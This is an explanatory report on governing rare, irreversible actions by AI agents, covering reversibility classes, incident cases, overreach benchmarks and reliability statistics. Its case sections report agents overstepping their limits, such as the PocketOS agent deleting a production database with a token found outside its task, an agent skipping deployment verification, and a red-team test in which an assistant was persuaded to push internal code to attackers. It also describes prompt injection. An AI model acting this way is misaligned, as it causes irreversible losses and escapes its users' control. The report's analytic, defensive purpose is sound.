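# Governing rare high-consequence actions by autonomous AI systems

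## Agents, actions and what makes an action high-consequence

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools to complete a task. It is built around a large language model, the same technology that writes a chatbot's replies, but an agent can also edit a file, send an email, release a payment or reconfigure a server. It can take many such actions in a row without further instructions. So far, agents are used most in software development, and less in customer service, sales and finance.

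Most of what agents do is routine reading, searching and drafting. A few of their actions move money, send data out of an organisation or change live infrastructure, and a mistake in one of these can do more harm than thousands of mistakes in routine work. Governing such actions means identifying them, deciding whether each may go ahead, limiting the damage when a decision is wrong, and keeping records that let an outsider reconstruct what happened.

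### From a task to an execution path

A company might use agents to handle supplier invoices. These agents read ledgers, email suppliers, pay bills and can change settings on the accounting database. When an employee tells one of them to settle the bills due this week, its language model cannot open the ledger itself, so it writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The request names a tool, in this case a database query, and supplies arguments such as a date range. *Deeper Dive* (Moore, 2026) explains that the software around the model then executes the request and returns the result. It also distinguishes between requesting a tool, executing it successfully and using its result correctly, since an agent can get one of these right and the next one wrong. For instance, a payment request may fail at the bank while the agent reports the bill as settled.

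The result of each call becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next output, and the model then chooses another call. The execution path is the ordered sequence of steps on one task, with their inputs and outputs. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) write it as P = (s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), where each step s consists of a type, an input and an observed output. A step may be a call to the language model, a call to an outside tool or a delegation to another agent, which then produces its own path. On a short path, the invoice agent might query the unpaid bills, compare them with purchase orders, email a supplier about a missing reference, read the reply and pay.

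The model picks each step in this sequence as it goes, and its output is partly random, so the same agent may take different paths on the same task. Kaptein and colleagues have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. Earlier steps also shape later ones. If the supplier's reply contains the wrong bank details, the agent can carry out every remaining step correctly and still pay the wrong account. A fraudster may also put instructions in the reply, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. This attack is known as prompt injection.

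Consequential steps tend to come late in a run. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) tracked agents' tool calls during benchmark tasks in software engineering and data analysis. In several configurations, reading and searching made up 60% to 80% of calls in the first quarter of a run and almost none in the last, when most calls were for writing and executing. The shift is less sharp than it appears, because the paper counts every shell command as writing or executing, even one that only lists files. Still, by the time an agent is ready to change something, it has usually taken in a lot of material that may be wrong, confidential or hostile. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a database and then emails an outside address. Neither step looks wrong alone, but together they may leak data.

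### Likelihood, loss and reversibility

A high-consequence action is one that would cause large or lasting loss if it were wrong, whether or not it is likely to be wrong. This definition separates three properties that people often combine when they call an action "risky": how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether the harm could be undone.

Engineers have long separated likelihood from loss. In a 1981 paper that *agent-risk* (2026) builds on, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick described a risk by listing what could happen, how likely each scenario is and what would follow from it. The separation matters because a rarer error can carry a larger expected loss. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the invoice company's agent misreads one ledger entry in 100, and each misreading costs $1 of somebody's time. The expected loss is one cent per entry. If the agent also sends one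 payment in 100,000 to the wrong account, at a cost of $40,000 each time, the expected loss is 40 cents per payment. That is forty times the expected loss per ledger entry, although the payment error is a thousand times rarer.

The definition of a high-consequence action leaves out the probability of error. Otherwise, an organisation could drop payments from its list because its agents seldom get them wrong, and so remove the checks where a single error costs most.

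Reversibility is also separate from size of loss. A misspelt name in an email to a supplier cannot be recalled, but it causes no loss. A wrong database setting may take one minute to correct, but if it has stopped all payments for six hours, the late fees remain. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) argue in *Can You Undo It?* that reversibility cannot stand in for a judgement of severity, because an action can do serious harm before an organisation compensates for it.

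### Reversibility classes

Researchers have proposed several scales of reversibility, and most share four classes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines them by whether a later action can undo or compensate for the first. An action is reversible if an inverse action can return the world exactly to its prior state. It is compensable if no exact inverse exists but a further action can lead to an acceptable state. It is irreversible if no compensation exists or the cost would be prohibitive. The fourth class is actions that change nothing outside the agent.

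| Reversibility class | Test | Example from the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Querying the ledger for unpaid bills |
| Reversible | A further action restores the earlier state exactly | Recategorising a ledger entry after saving the old value |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known cost | Scheduling a payment that the bank will cancel for a fee until the evening |
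| Irreversible | Neither restoration nor acceptable compensation is available | Releasing a bank transfer; emailing a supplier |

Waghmare and Sufi add a fifth class, "hard to recover", between the last two, for cases where recovery needs a person, an outside process or an open-ended amount of work. They put changes to access rights and credentials in this class.

Their more useful contribution is a strict test for the word "reversible". An earlier state can be restored exactly only if a full record of it exists, the person or system on whose authority the agent acts can already write it back without anyone else's help, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log with the old value of a database setting meets only the first requirement. If the wrong setting opened customer records to the internet for an hour, restoring the old value does not remove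 any copies made during that time.

Undoing an action can also cause damage. Waghmare and Sufi had a program edit test files, let a second writer make a later change, and then tried to reverse the first edit. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in every case. A method that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to resolve when they changed the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added, even though the database then looked as it had at the start. These were small tests on artificial files, chosen to probe particular claims, and they don't measure how often recovery fails. They do show that having an undo command is a weak argument for letting an agent proceed alone.

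An action's class depends on the arguments passed to the tool, not just on which tool is called. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) can place two calls to the same tool in different tiers, such as a narrow read and a bulk export. Classification can also depend on who would have to undo the action. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) counts an action as irreversible when the running system cannot restore the earlier state on its own, so deleting a file from a remote store outside its control qualifies even if the store's owner might have a backup. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) replaces classes with a graded scale that runs from 0 for a read to 1.00 for a permanent deletion, with an external email at 0.80 and a committed payment at 0.90. It tells deployers to adjust these values to account for backups or approval steps.

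The schemes can classify emails very differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026) treats a mistaken notification as compensable, because a cancellation message can follow it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* treats any sent email as irreversible, and Waghmare and Sufi do the same for content deliberately sent to outsiders. The stricter reading seems the safer default, because a correction may repair a misunderstanding but cannot retrieve a confidential attachment.

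### A payment, a data export and a deployment

A payment can become irreversible within minutes. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions in finance into twelve classes and rates a trade within its cancellation window as partially reversible, but the release of a wire transfer as irreversible. If the invoice agent pays $40,000 to an account number from a forged email, the company can stop the payment only before it is released. Such an error is unlikely on any given day, but the loss is large. A duplicate payment to an honest supplier is less serious because the supplier will probably return the money, although the company then depends on the supplier's cooperation.

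An agent can export confidential data without malice or an attacker's involvement. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an agent that wanted to share a script for debugging and built a command to post it to GitHub Gist, a service for publishing pieces of code. The permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks such a command because the user may regard the contents as confidential. The loss depends entirely on the contents, ranging from none for a harmless script to potentially severe for one containing a database password. Deleting the post would not recall copies that others had already made.

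In Anthropic's infrastructure example, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. The deployment itself may count as reversible, since engineers can often reinstall the previous version of a program quickly, but it may have irreversible effects on everyone who shares the infrastructure, such as lost orders or corrupted records. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* classifies production deployments and changes to permissions as irreversible. *agent-risk* notes that one provider separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent had deleted production data.

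### How common irreversible actions are

The best-known measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which customers' software uses to access its models. It then used Claude to assess each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation. About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and in 73% a human appeared to be involved in some way.

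The three percentages describe all tool calls together, so we can't tell from them how many of the irreversible actions had a human involved. If 27% of calls had no human involved, that is roughly 270,000 calls, more than enough to include every irreversible action in the sample. The share of calls with a human involved is also an upper bound, because when Anthropic's staff checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved but sometimes saw involvement where there was none. Human involvement also fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

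The 0.8% figure is even less certain. It covers one provider's customers between late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could not link separate calls into sessions, so a ledger query and the email that leaked its contents would count as two unrelated events. It also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, which would push the figure above the true share. It did not know whether the trades Claude ordered ever took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. Sampling by call pushes the figure down, because a long coding job with hundreds of small file edits contributes far more calls than a short job that ends in a payment, and software engineering made up nearly half the sample. Irreversible actions would look much more common if measured per task. For tasks that average 125 calls, 0.8% works out to an average of one irreversible action per task.

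Two more recent studies measure how agent use is changing, though neither gives the share of actions that are irreversible. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 publicly available agent tools for the UK AI Security Institute. Tools that modify something, rather than read or analyse it, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of tool packages that can execute payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein counted downloads and could not observe whether agents then called the tools. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that active users of OpenAI's agent Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Both studies suggest that an estimate of the irreversible share from early 2026, when coding dominated, may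 already be too low.

In *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage computer infrastructure, reviewers flagged 27 of 16,511 recorded commands as risky. Of these, 22 were attempts to probe the test system itself and three were destructive file operations, which made up about one in 5,500 commands. *InfraBench* warns that this is not a calibrated risk rate, because the records do not show that reviewers examined every command. Waghmare and Sufi provisionally labelled 115 of the 536 agent tools in their registry (21.5%) irreversible, whereas under 1% of the calls in Anthropic's sample were. The registry and the sample cover different tools, but the difference fits the general picture that agents have access to irreversible actions far more often than they take them.

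Suppose the invoice company's agents together take 1,000,000 actions a day. At Anthropic's share of 0.8%, 8,000 of those are irreversible, or about one every eleven seconds. The daily total is invented, and a real accounts department would probably exceed 0.8%, since its job includes emailing and paying suppliers. Irreversible actions are not always high-consequence, because most of the 8,000 would be ordinary emails and small payments in which an error would do little harm. The other 992,000 may include a high-consequence action, such as a change to a database setting that anyone could reverse in a minute but that stops every payment until somebody notices.

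## What has gone wrong, and how often agents exceed their authority

The AI agent incidents that reach the news are the rare, expensive ones. In 2026 a coding agent deleted a company's live database, an accounting agent ran up a $50,000 bill in under an hour, and thieves who took $6.3 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange used the exchange's own AI tool in the theft. These cases help explain how damage happens and which checks were missing. To measure how often agents overreach, researchers have built tests that count any action outside the authority the user granted, whether or not it causes visible harm.

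### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mainly car rental companies, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. The deletion required an access token, a string of characters that works like a password for software. The agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task.

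The token was meant to let PocketOS add and remove web domains, but it also authorized all of Railway's other operations, including deleting production volumes. The agent used it in a one-line request that named the volume. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, reports that this single call deleted the production database and all the volume-level backups. The backups were lost because Railway kept them on the same volume as the data.

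Railway's interface accepted the request because the token was valid. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, the interface did not require confirmation or a typed confirmation phrase, or check which environment the caller was working in. The first two would have been weak protection unless a person had to respond, since an agent can type a phrase as easily as it can send a request. A token that worked only for web domains would have stopped the deletion whatever the agent decided.

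PocketOS first fell back on a three-month-old backup, and the rental companies that were its customers lost reservations, sign-ups and other records they needed for the weekend. Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* also reports that Railway told Business Insider it had recovered the data. Both accounts are secondhand, though they agree. The recovery came too late to help the rental companies that weekend. The deletion still counts as irreversible by the test in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, because neither the agent nor PocketOS could have recovered the data alone.

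Crane also published the agent's written explanation. According to VPNCentral's summary, the agent admitted that it had guessed instead of verifying and had acted without permission. This admission is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text in front of it, which may not match what produced the action. The request itself and the token's permissions are stronger evidence.

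### A runaway loop and a theft

The accounting agent caused damage without an attacker's involvement, and none of its actions looked dangerous on its own. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells the case from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security firm, and from press coverage of it. An unnamed global financial-services company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it read and write access to its billing databases. The agent reached a record containing a corrupted null value, a damaged marker for an empty field, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. It kept trying corrections, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. The calls cost about $50,000, and the agent disrupted live business transactions.

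That works out to about $3.33 per call, at more than four calls a second. A gate that checked each call separately, and required a person's approval for anything over $100, would probably have let them all through. The company had no limit on total spending. A ceiling of $500 for the task, for example, would have stopped the agent after about 150 calls, or roughly 36 seconds. Churchill recommends that the system check such a ceiling before each paid call, and that an agent be required to stop and call a person when it meets an error it cannot resolve.

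A spending limit might not have protected the transactions. Churchill attributes that part of the harm to the agent's write access and argues that the agent needed only to read the ledger and propose corrections. This seems plausible, but outsiders can't check it because the company is unnamed. It is also debatable whether the agent overreached at all, since it was doing its assigned job with tools it was allowed to use, and apparently nobody had told it how much it could spend.

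Human attackers chose the target and planned the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, so the case is poor evidence of how agents behave when left alone. The campaign began in June 2026. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that the attackers compromised two software engineers' computers through a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement. They then used a third engineer's computer to take the money on 29 October. Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026) reports that the attackers also used an internal AI tool. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that they used it to reach the wallet systems, which hold and send customers' funds.

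The withdrawals caused the damage. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update*, issued the day after the theft, that the attackers had apparently gained access to a service container, a packaged program running on its servers, and used it to submit unauthorised withdrawals. It had found no sign that they had stolen the private keys that control the wallets. The exchange's own systems therefore seem to have processed the thieves' requests much as they would process a customer's. The withdrawals went on for nearly four hours, at an average of about $1.6 billion an hour, so whatever limits Binance had on outgoing funds did not stop them in time. Binance and its partners later froze close to half the money.

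It is hard to judge how much the AI tool contributed. Fake job interviews and tampered software are familiar methods of intrusion, and someone who controls an engineer's computer can usually use whatever tools the engineer could, including any AI tool with access to wallet systems. A check on the size and pace of withdrawals would have helped whether the request came from a person, an ordinary program or an agent.

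### Source code sent outside

Pogorelec (2026), in *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, describes an example of data export from a security test by Mandiant. The test targeted an internal AI assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the systems that build and release its software. Mandiant's testers convinced the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and gave it an access token for a repository they controlled on GitHub, a code-hosting site on the company's list of approved domains. The assistant copied sensitive internal repositories and pushed them to the testers' account.

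The system did not check which GitHub account would receive the code. A list of approved domains cannot distinguish a company's GitHub account from a stranger's, because both web addresses are the same up to the account name. A path policy, which judges an action in light of earlier steps, could also have caught the transfer, since the assistant had just read confidential code and was about to send it somewhere new. The test shows that the weakness existed at one company, but not how often attackers use it.

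Mandiant also investigated a real theft of source code at a software-as-a-service company. An attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended an outside software package that the attacker had poisoned. Accepting the recommendation let the attacker install a program that stole credentials, then release the self-spreading Shai-Hulud worm across about 100 internal repositories. The worm sent out secrets and product source code. The attacker also poisoned a package under the company's own name, which infected a second employee's machine.

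The decisive step here came well before any data left. Developers routinely install packages, and a gate that checked only outgoing data would have had nothing to examine when the assistant made its recommendation. Mandiant advises companies to check every package an AI recommends against a list of approved packages and a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

### How often agents overreach in tests

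The PocketOS agent had the technical access to delete a volume, but its user had not authorised it to do so. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) measures how often agents take actions that they have the access to perform but not the authority. Its test, AuthorizationBench, describes each task by a contract A = (I, C, O), where I is the user's instruction, C is a list of criteria for completing the task, and O is a list of specific actions outside the user's authorisation. A run is complete if it meets at least one criterion in C, and it counts as overreach if the agent performs at least one action in O. The overreach rate is the share of runs that count as overreach.

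An agent can complete its task and exceed its authority in the same run. In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix, but it also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions, drawn from social media, news reports, legal and policy documents, and research. They turned these into tasks, then varied the setting, the stakes or the kind of pressure on the agent, for a total of 286 tasks. Every task could be completed properly, and no access control blocked the forbidden action. A simulated user answered the agent's questions and refused any proposal that went beyond the task. Four models attempted each task at two levels of reasoning effort in three frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools),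 which made 6,864 runs.

The agents overreached in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was lowest for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at 10.5%, and highest for Z.ai's GLM 5.3, at 26.6%, both with high reasoning effort in OpenAI's framework. Each of these two rates comes from 286 runs, so sampling error alone is about ±4 percentage points for Sol and ±5 for GLM. The extremes clearly differ, but small differences between combinations in the middle of the range mean little, especially since many tasks are variants of the same original case. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%).

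A test that checked only whether agents finished their work would have passed most of the runs with overreach. Of the 6,327 completed runs, 1,209 (19.1%) included overreach, and the rate among unfinished runs was about the same. Completion and overreach rates were uncorrelated across the 24 combinations of model, effort and framework. However, three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks, so completion rates varied too little for this to be strong evidence that the two are unrelated.

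Two of the comparisons matter most for high-consequence actions. In 91 pairs of tasks, only one version had a forbidden action that would directly harm safety or privacy. The agents overreached in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% on the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The agents therefore showed little or no extra caution when the stakes were higher. In another 87 pairs, they overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their material (17.6%). This fits the PocketOS and accounting cases, in which the trouble began with a credential mismatch and a damaged record.

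Agents overreached in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. The association held after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for model, framework, effort and type of task, but it does not prove that asking caused the difference, because the agents chose when to ask, and a more careful agent may both ask more and overreach less. The simulated user also always refused out-of-scope proposals, whereas a busy employee might approve one.

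*DelegationBench* (2026) points out that AuthorizationBench measures only one kind of error, overreach, and only when agents act. An agent that interrupted its user over every trivial step could score well on overreach and be useless in practice. *DelegationBench* also finds that models ask less often when acting than they judge they should. An agent's correct answer to a hypothetical question about authority is therefore weak evidence that it will stop when the situation arises.

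### Frameworks that ask before continuing

The software around a model may affect overreach as much as the model does. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ordinary requests with no attacker involved. They call an action overeager if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or by implication, and it either changes something or reads a location that the researchers had marked as sensitive in advance. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup file that holds the only copy of some production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials.

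The full benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI are permissive frameworks, which let the agent carry on by default, while OpenHands asks before continuing. Three models ran in all four, with these shares of runs containing at least one overeager action:

| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
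| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in about one in 90 runs in OpenHands but more than one in four in Claude Code. Asking did not seem to reduce task completion much, since OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and the other products between 69.9% and 73.5%. However, Qu and colleagues left out the OpenHands runs that timed out, which may make its results look better than they were. They also compared whole products, so they could not isolate the effect of asking, which would have required switching that one feature on and off within the same product.

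OpenHands was also one of the three frameworks in AuthorizationBench, where the average rates by framework ranged only from 18.1% to 19.7%. The two tests used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues also gave every framework the same business tools and the same user to consult, which may have removed much of the difference in default permissions that Qu and colleagues were measuring. If so, the benefit comes from how a deployer configures permissions, and switching to OpenHands would not guarantee it.

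Qu and colleagues also tested whether telling an agent what the user has consented to reduces overeager actions. In a pilot with 76 scenarios, they gave Claude Code each request with and without a statement of that consent. With GLM-4.6 as the model, the overeager rate was zero with the statement and 17.1% without it. For two other models, the rate was 12 and 17 percentage points higher without the statement. But the pilot scenarios were hand-picked. In the main benchmark, where other features of the scenarios varied at random, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 points. The smaller figure is a better estimate of the average benefit a deployer could expect from adding such a statement.

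The benchmark's scoring is a lesser concern. Fixed rules decided which runs were overeager. A person re-examined 50 runs and found that the rules had missed no overeager ones, but about a quarter of the runs they flagged were not overeager. All the mistakes came from one of the 24 types of scenario. The published rates may therefore be somewhat too high, but correcting them probably wouldn't close the gap between OpenHands and the rest.

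### From test rates and incident counts to real frequencies

The 19.2% and 27.7% figures do not estimate how often agents overreach at work. Zhang and colleagues based every task on a situation in which an agent had already overreached, or on a variant of one. Qu and colleagues included a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent would set off fewer of its traps than a scripted overeager one, so every scenario contained a trap. Both methods are sensible for comparing agents, since tasks on which every agent behaves well reveal no differences. But they make opportunities to overreach far more common than they are likely to be in a real workplace, such as an accounts department.

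If T stands for a task that contains such a temptation, the real rate is

P(overreach) = P(T) × P(overreach | T) + P(not T) × P(overreach | not T).

The benchmarks estimate only the chance of overreach given a temptation, P(overreach | T), and only for their own mix of temptations. Suppose the invoice company's million daily actions make up 8,000 tasks of 125 actions each. If 1% of those tasks contain a comparable temptation, a rate of 19.2% gives about 15 overreaches a day. If 10% do, it gives about 154. Both figures leave out overreach on the remaining tasks. The company would have to study its own records to find P(T), the share of its tasks that contain a temptation.

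Some features of AuthorizationBench instead lower its measured rate of overreach. It counts only forbidden actions listed in advance, so an agent that oversteps in some other way passes. Each run is limited to five minutes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether overreach becomes more common as a job runs for hours. The 44 original cases also came from public sources in English, and may reflect which failures people choose to document.

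Even a perfect list of incidents can't show how often agents cause damage, because it doesn't include the total number of tasks they performed. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker, though Cyera sells security products for AI agents and so has some interest in a high count. The rate would be about one in 53,000 if those cases came from ten million tasks, and one in 53 million if they came from ten billion. A rising count could mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that more victims report what happened.

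An accurate list of incidents gives a minimum for how many have occurred. It can also help a deployer find missing controls, as the PocketOS case does for access tokens and backups. But the PocketOS case is known because its founder chose to publish it. The company with the accounting agent has stayed anonymous, and others may have said nothing. Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls has a known total, which these lists lack, but it counts irreversible actions whether or not they were mistakes. Combining the lists with this sample would not give a failure rate, because they cover different agents over different periods.

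## Why tests of typical behaviour say little about rare actions

Incident lists cannot give a deployer the failure rate of its own agents, and testing them on ordinary work only partly fills that gap. If the invoice company ran its agents through a large sample of ordinary work and released any agent with a low enough error rate, it would learn how well they do routine work, but little about the payments, exports and configuration changes that could cost it most. Such a test has four problems, each needing its own remedy: the overall error rate doesn't show which errors cause the largest losses, the sample contains few irreversible actions, live work differs from the test, and most scoring ignores harm an agent does while completing a task.

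### Averages hide losses

Suppose ordinary actions fail 2% of the time at a cost of $1, and irreversible actions fail 0.1% of the time at a cost of $50,000. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, the expected loss per action is

(0.992 × 0.02 × $1) + (0.008 × 0.001 × $50,000) = $0.01984 + $0.40 = $0.41984.

Over a million actions, the agents would make 19,840 ordinary errors, costing $19,840 in total, and eight irreversible errors, costing $400,000 in total. The irreversible errors would account for about 95% of the combined cost.

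If the failure rate of irreversible actions rises tenfold, to 1%, the expected loss also rises almost tenfold, to $4.02 per action, but the overall error rate rises only from 1.985% to 1.992%. In a test of 20,000 actions, the company would expect about 397 errors before the change and 398 after it. Chance alone typically shifts that count by about 20 in either direction, so the company would not notice the increase.

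These costs are invented, and $50,000 is far too much for the average misdirected email. But at the original failure rates, irreversible actions still cause more than half of the expected loss as long as their failures cost more than $2,480 on average.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and combined their consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They report safety separately, because an average could make an agent look reliable when it causes a catastrophe 1% of the time and behaves safely otherwise. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. Severity weights run from 0.25 to 1, so a severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, whereas the costs in the invoice example differ by a factor of 50,000. An agent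 that commits one severe violation in every 1,000 tasks would score 0.999 out of 1.

Anthropic warns that low averages in its own study can similarly hide the riskiest deployments. Claude scored the risk of each tool call from 1 to 10, and Anthropic published the average for each group of similar calls. Deploying fixes to production web applications averaged 3.6, but that group could include many harmless updates and a few that would take a shop offline.

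### A large test contains few irreversible actions

The company could count failures of irreversible actions separately, but it would have much less data. A test of 20,000 typical actions contains only about 160 irreversible ones. Even if all 160 succeed, the true failure rate of irreversible actions could be well above zero.

Let p be the probability that an irreversible action fails, and suppose the test contains n such actions, each an independent trial with the same p. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

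(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 160 trials without a failure, the bound is 3/160, or about 1.9%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test cannot rule out 1.9%. At that rate, 150 of the invoice agents' 8,000 daily irreversible actions would be failures.

| Irreversible trials, none failing | Typical actions needed to obtain them | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures per day at that rate |
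|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 20,000 | 1.9% | 150 |
| 3,000 | 375,000 | 0.1% | 8 |
| 30,000 | 3.75 million | 0.01% | 0.8 |
| 300,000 | 37.5 million | 0.001% | 0.08 |

Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes 300,000 trials of irreversible actions without a failure, or 37.5 million typical actions. An agent must be much more reliable than the target to have a good chance of passing. An agent that fails once in 100,000 trials would pass only 5% of the time, and one that is ten times as reliable would pass 74% of the time. After a single failure, the company would need about 474,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

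The real upper bound is probably higher, for two reasons. First, if only one in ten irreversible actions is high-consequence, the test of 20,000 actions contains 16 of them, and the upper bound on their failure rate is about 17%. Second, the trials may not be independent. If the 160 irreversible actions came from ten payment scenarios repeated 16 times each, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario, the test would provide only as much evidence as ten independent trials, and the bound would be 26%.

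Published tests of agents are often this small. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, had agents reconfigure an emulated computer network that was already carrying other customers' services. They want the probability of damaging one of those services to be around 1 in 100,000, and they use the rule of three to work out how many runs they would need to show this. No agent damaged a service in what they describe as a pilot study, but it had 20, 6 or 4 runs for each type of interface, depending on the task. The corresponding upper bounds on the probability of damage are 14%, 39% and 53%. The researchers attribute the lack of damage partly to the network, which kept customers' services isolated from one another.

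Rabanser and colleagues' safety results have the same limitation. In a simulated airline's customer service, they found that severe violations were rare and that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. But their main test ran each model five times on each of 26 tasks. A model with no severe violations in those 130 runs could still commit severe violations in about 2.3% of runs, even if repeated runs of the same task counted as independent.

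### The precedent in software reliability

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long NASA would have to test such software. If a program receives K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, the probability that it fails within t hours is

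1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp).

Suppose the probability that software fails on a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. Software that just meets this requirement would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies in parallel until one failed would take 114 years.

One proposed shortcut was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, they should fail together only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli note that the true rate of joint failure could be a thousand times higher, and that a century of testing would probably still not reveal it. In an experiment they cite, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far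 more joint failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. A company would make the same mistake if it multiplied its agent's error rate by the miss rate of a second AI model that checks the agent's work, without evidence that the two fail independently.

Another approach is to keep testing and fixing until failures become rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why reliability improves more slowly as this continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. In one military-style command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without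 failures gives confidence that it has not. An agent's developer faces the same problem after replacing the model or rewriting its instructions, because the earlier trials tested a different system.

A calculation by Littlewood and Strigini helps explain these requirements. Even at one failure per billion hours in a critical flight system, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. The invoice company could tolerate a much higher rate because its errors lose money rather than kill people. But it takes so many irreversible actions that, at a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, one would fail about every 12 days.

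### Test conditions differ from live ones

The rule of three gives a bound on the failure rate for the mix of situations in the test. Let f(x) be the agent's probability of failure in situation x, q(x) that situation's share of the test and w(x) its share of live work. Then

test failure rate = Σ q(x) f(x), and

live failure rate = Σ w(x) f(x).

An agent's failure rates in testing and in live use can differ widely even if it behaves the same way in both. Suppose a company's agent takes 8,000 irreversible actions a day, and one in 1,000 of them follows an email with forged bank details. If the agent falls for half of these forgeries but makes no other errors, its live failure rate is 1 in 2,000, or four failures a day. If the test contains no forged emails, the agent will pass 300,000 trials without a failure, and the company will conclude that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. The true rate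 is fifty times that, and more trials of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

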